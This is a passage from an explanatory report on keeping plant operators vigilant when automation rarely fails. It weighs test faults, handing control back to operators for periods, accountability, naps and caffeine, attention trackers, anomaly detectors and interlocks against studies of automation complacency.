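The solvent vessel shows how large this trade-off could be. Suppose its sensor drifts for six hours once in five years, and an operator compares the two gauges every hour with a d′ of 4. If misses and false alarms matter equally, an ideal observer would report drift in 41% of the comparisons where it is present and raise a false alarm about once in ten years. Now add one test drift a week, each lasting a single comparison. An ideal observer who treated tests and real drifts alike would report about 77% and raise about five false alarms a year. Real operators probably adjust less, but five false alarms a year are worth accepting in a plant where a missed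 drift does serious damage.

Testing operators with a false reading on a live plant is dangerous if anyone acts on the reading. The safest design would change only the copy on the operator's screen, while the controller, alarms and interlocks kept using the real value. The software would end the test when the operator reported the reading, when a real alarm sounded, or after a fixed time. A supervisor would know about each test and could cancel it. Engineers should also choose readings for which the operator's first response is a phone call, because she might respond to others by moving a valve.

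Operators might also dismiss a real fault as a test. With one test a week and one real drift in five years, about 260 of every 261 drifts would be tests. The crew would therefore need a firm rule to treat every drift as real until someone told them otherwise. Equipment can also stay in its test state by mistake. Buncefield's high-level switch failed because nothing held its test lever in the working position.

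A plant can avoid these dangers by keeping tests off the live display. Once a shift, operators could judge 40 recorded traces in a separate window and get immediate feedback. At ten seconds each, this would take less than seven minutes. These tests would not make anyone open the page with the second gauge, but that page could show a code that changes every few hours, which operators copy into the log. The plant could then check whether operators had opened the page, without having to falsify a reading.

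Managers could instead select people who are good at finding rare targets. In the study that describes Wolfe's experiments, 141 students took several short tests, and five measures from these tests together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The best single predictor was how well they found the same targets when these were common. Students who did better also searched longer before giving up. Selection might raise detection without adding false alarms, but it is not yet known whether students who are good at finding a letter T among Ls would also be good plant operators.

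### Giving the work back for a while

An operator who has stopped checking a reliable system may start again after doing its job by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three half-hour sessions with a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments. An automatic routine monitored the engine gauges, and people caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been catching too few failures did. When the routine took over again, both groups caught significantly more of its failures.

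In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) put the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, someone who had been catching 30% of failures would catch about 50%. They found no other study that directly tested whether shifting work between people and automation helps people manage automation failures. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show how often a plant would need to repeat the exercise. The comparison groups had no interruption during the manual period, so a change of task might explain some of the benefit.

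Manual control can be expensive. The AI controller at Yokkaichi uses about 40% less steam than operators did. If operators took over for one hour in every 12-hour shift and immediately returned to their old steam use, the column would use about 6% more steam than under full-time AI control. Ten minutes in every 90, the proportion in the experiment, would add about 7%. A plant could avoid most of this cost by having operators practise on a simulator, but then they would not be watching the real column.

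Each change of control has its own drawbacks. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, argues that handovers make regular switching a problem in the long term. O'Hara and Higgins warn that a switch can interrupt other work, and that people may lose track of what they are now responsible for. However, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults alternate between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual. Returning to manual may be much harder for someone who has not moved a valve for a year.

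People generally prefer to decide for themselves when to take over, according to O'Hara and Higgins. But an operator who trusts the controller completely has little reason to switch it off. A fixed schedule of manual periods would avoid this problem, provided the crew could postpone one when the plant was unstable.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that shifts work to or from people as conditions change. Measures of safety and of handling failures improved by 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). With an improvement of that size, the average person using such a system would do better than about 62% of people without one. But some comparison groups had fixed automation and others had none. O'Hara and Higgins point out that a comparison with manual work alone cannot separate the benefit of shifting the work from the benefit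 of automating it.

A plant could also leave part of the job with the operator permanently. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that people in a simulated air traffic control task dealt more quickly with conflicts the automation had missed when it normally did less of the work. O'Hara and Higgins describe a similar result from 2001, in which students coped more consistently with the failure of a fault-finding aid that had only guided their search than with the failure of one that had diagnosed faults for them. In a 2008 study, though, people followed wrong advice about half the times they could have, however much the system did for them. If operators at Yokkaichi went back to typing in the AI's recommended settings, they would have to look at the column, but they might still accept a bad setting.

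### Scheduled readings and someone to answer for them

Scheduled readings also make operators check the gauges, without changing who controls the plant. An operator who checks a gauge exactly once an hour will look at least once during any fault that lasts an hour or more, and has a 50% chance of looking during one that lasts 30 minutes. If each reading takes two minutes, the schedule uses 24 minutes of a 12-hour shift. The main weakness of scheduled readings is that operators can write down the number they expect. Asking for both gauge readings and the difference between them makes this harder.

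The schedule may work better if somebody asks about the results. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this in six experiments with 1,370 people, using office and customer-service tasks. In the first, 200 people played marketing staff and decided whether to accept four social media posts written by AI. Two of the posts contained errors, such as a claim that a shop was open all day and night. Some participants learned that they would have to justify their decisions to a manager, and others that a basic check was enough and no manager would review the posts.

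People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each extra point on that measure was associated with about 1.75 times the odds of accepting the false opening hours. But accountability and previous experience with AI together explained only 7% of the variation in complacency. When the researchers controlled for complacency, accountability was not reliably associated with accepting either faulty post. The analysis also used people's ratings of how accountable they felt instead of the instructions they had received, which weakens the case that accountability caused the difference.

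In another experiment, which used a customer's refund request, feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complicated and people also had other urgent work. This agrees with the flight-simulator finding that people neglect to check automation mostly when they are busy. It also suggests that accountability would help less on a quiet night, when an operator has plenty of time to check but little reason to.

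The last experiment compared holding people accountable for results with holding them accountable for following the right steps. Complacent people were less inclined to accept AI errors when they had to answer for the result. A logbook of hourly readings mostly enforces the steps, and a plant whose sensor fails once in five years has few results to judge anyone by unless it introduces test faults. Le and Kunz also found that complacency made people less willing to check more when they depended on one another's work. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* reports their advice to make one named person responsible for monitoring, even in a team, and to consider rotating the job.

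Filming people is a simpler way to make them feel accountable. Miyazaki had 100 students search for tools among other objects, once while two cameras filmed them and once unfilmed. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, being filmed lowered the miss rate from 33.4% to 30.7%. Students became slightly more willing to report a tool, without a reliable rise in false alarms. The effect is small, and operators filmed every night might soon stop noticing the cameras.

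### Naps, light, caffeine and activity

The best evidence on sleepiness supports planned naps. *Brazilian air traffic controllers exhibit excessive sleepiness* (Ribas, Almeida and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2009 study in which 28 controllers each worked four night shifts and had 40 minutes to nap on two of them. Sleep at work was short and poor, but controllers did better on the psychomotor vigilance task on nap nights. Their brain activity also showed greater alertness in the last hour of the shift. The study did not measure whether they noticed more problems in their normal work.

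If each of three operators takes a 40-minute nap in turn, the control room has one person fewer for two hours. People can also be groggy just after waking, so each operator needs some time before taking over the desk again. Managers may dislike paying people to sleep. But some workers doze off on night shifts anyway, as Åkerstedt's recordings showed, and a planned nap at least allows a colleague to cover.

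Bright light in the control room can make people more alert at night. It can also delay the body clock, which helps someone with several more night shifts but hinders someone about to return to day shifts. Daylight on the way home makes it harder for the clock to adjust to night work. Ribas and colleagues list going home without sunglasses among the habits that increase controllers' sleepiness, but although they measured sleepiness, they did not measure those habits.

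Caffeine acts quickly and is cheap, but the body typically takes about five hours to remove half of it. An operator who drinks coffee at 4 a.m. will still have about half the caffeine in her body at 9 a.m., when she may be trying to sleep, and she could start the next night more tired. Coffee early in the shift interferes less with her sleep, but it also helps her less just before dawn.

Activity probably helps for only a short time, as Jensen's ratings and Åkerstedt's rumble-strip results suggest. Several short, safe tasks, such as reading the gauges aloud, spread between 3 and 6 a.m. therefore seem better than one long task.

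### Devices that track attention

A device that detected a lapse could wake the operator or alert a colleague. In *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried to build one using EEG and eye tracking. Thirty nuclear engineering students each answered 110 questions, 72 of them about short videos of a simulated reactor, and rated their own attention after each question. The researchers then trained software to tell attentive from inattentive answers. On the reactor questions, the software was correct about 88% of the time with EEG alone and 90% with eye tracking added.

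Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because software that always answered "attentive" would have been right 82% of the time. Across all the questions, the researchers labelled 2,656 cases attentive and 578 inattentive. They did not report missed lapses and false alarms separately, so 90% accuracy with that mix of cases could mean that the software caught 45% of lapses without a false alarm, or caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of attentive periods. If it judged an attentive operator every five seconds and was wrong 10% of the time, it would flag her 864 times in a 12-hour shift. Waiting for several bad readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay warnings of real lapses.

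The researchers split the cases at random into training and test data, so the same student could appear in both, and the accuracy for a new person might be lower. They also kept out light and sound. In a control room, as O'Hara and Higgins note, movement interferes with such measurements, and the readings can change very quickly. Three electrodes on the forehead did about as well as all 21, so operators might need only a headband, though they may object to an employer recording their brain activity.

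A lapse detector can also trigger transfers of work between a person and automation. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* reports that air traffic controllers performed better when brain signals triggered extra assistance. On a quiet night, though, extra assistance would leave a bored operator with even less to do, so the system would have to give her work instead. Johnson found that triggers based on a person's state produced larger benefits than triggers based on poor performance, which some people experienced as a rebuke. Trackers of this kind don't help when an alert operator is looking at the wrong page.

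### Alarms for unusual behaviour

Anomaly detectors, programs that compare a plant's behaviour with what is normal, can relieve operators of much of the search for faults. A warning that two level gauges disagree shows the operator where to look and makes the fault obvious. The detectors work as well at 5 a.m. as at noon. But operators may stop checking a good detector, as they may with any reliable system, and may take the absence of a warning as proof that the plant is healthy.

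An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose that an operator working alone catches 50% of faults. The plant installs software that catches 95% of the kinds of fault it covers and none of the others. The operator relies on it, and her own detection rate falls to 20% for every kind of fault:

| Share of faults the software covers | Caught before installation | Caught after installation |
|---|---|---|
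| 20% | 50% | 35% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 81% |

The plant catches more faults overall only if the software covers more than about 40% of them. Even in the last row, faults the software doesn't cover are much more likely to go unnoticed than before. The plant could limit this loss by telling operators exactly what the software covers and directing their scheduled readings at everything else. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly suggests that organisations benefit when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to check.

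The detector can fail too, as the wrongly set comparison function at Buncefield apparently did. A nightly test could feed each detector a recorded fault, using a copy of the plant's data, and call the maintenance team if the detector missed it. For a tank, the recorded fault could be a level reading that stays flat during filling, which might have exposed the wrong settings at Buncefield. The test wouldn't rely on anyone's vigilance, but it would only cover faults that engineers had thought to include.

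### More engaging work or less dependence on it

People who see boredom as the main problem want to give operators better displays and more to do. The drone experiments and Hancock's criticism of laboratory tasks both suggest this approach. Others, like Bainbridge, doubt that anyone can stay attentive for long to something that almost never happens. This suggests designing the plant so that its safety never depends on someone noticing a fault unaided.

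Where engineers can foresee a fault, an interlock protects against it better than improved operator detection does. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs once in five years. An operator who catches 12% of such faults misses one about every six years. Raising her detection rate to 66%, a very large improvement, would extend this to about 15 years. An interlock that fails once in 100 times would miss one every 500 years, even if the operator caught none. This assumes that the interlock has its own sensor and is tested regularly.

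Automatic protection also has drawbacks. It may shut down a healthy plant, which on a power grid can cut off customers, and it can't protect against a fault that nobody has imagined. O'Hara and Higgins argue that people remain necessary for unforeseen events and as a last defence when automation fails. Engaging work has a clear advantage in unforeseen events, because an operator who knows how the plant normally behaves may notice a problem that engineers didn't anticipate.

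The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many serious faults engineers can foresee. Buncefield and Texas City both involved overfilling, one of the most foreseeable faults, and both sites had a high-level alarm that failed. Better maintenance and independent protection would have been a more reliable remedy than more attentive staff. Unfamiliar faults may have no such remedy, and for those, keeping operators involved is worth some loss of efficiency.

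Some designs combine the two approaches. A control system could stop filling a tank after each hour unless an operator confirmed that two independent gauges agreed. The flow would then stop if she fell asleep or forgot, and the confirmation would give her a regular reason to look at the tank. But if the gauges agreed every time for years, she might start confirming without reading them, so the system should require her to enter both readings and then do the comparison itself.
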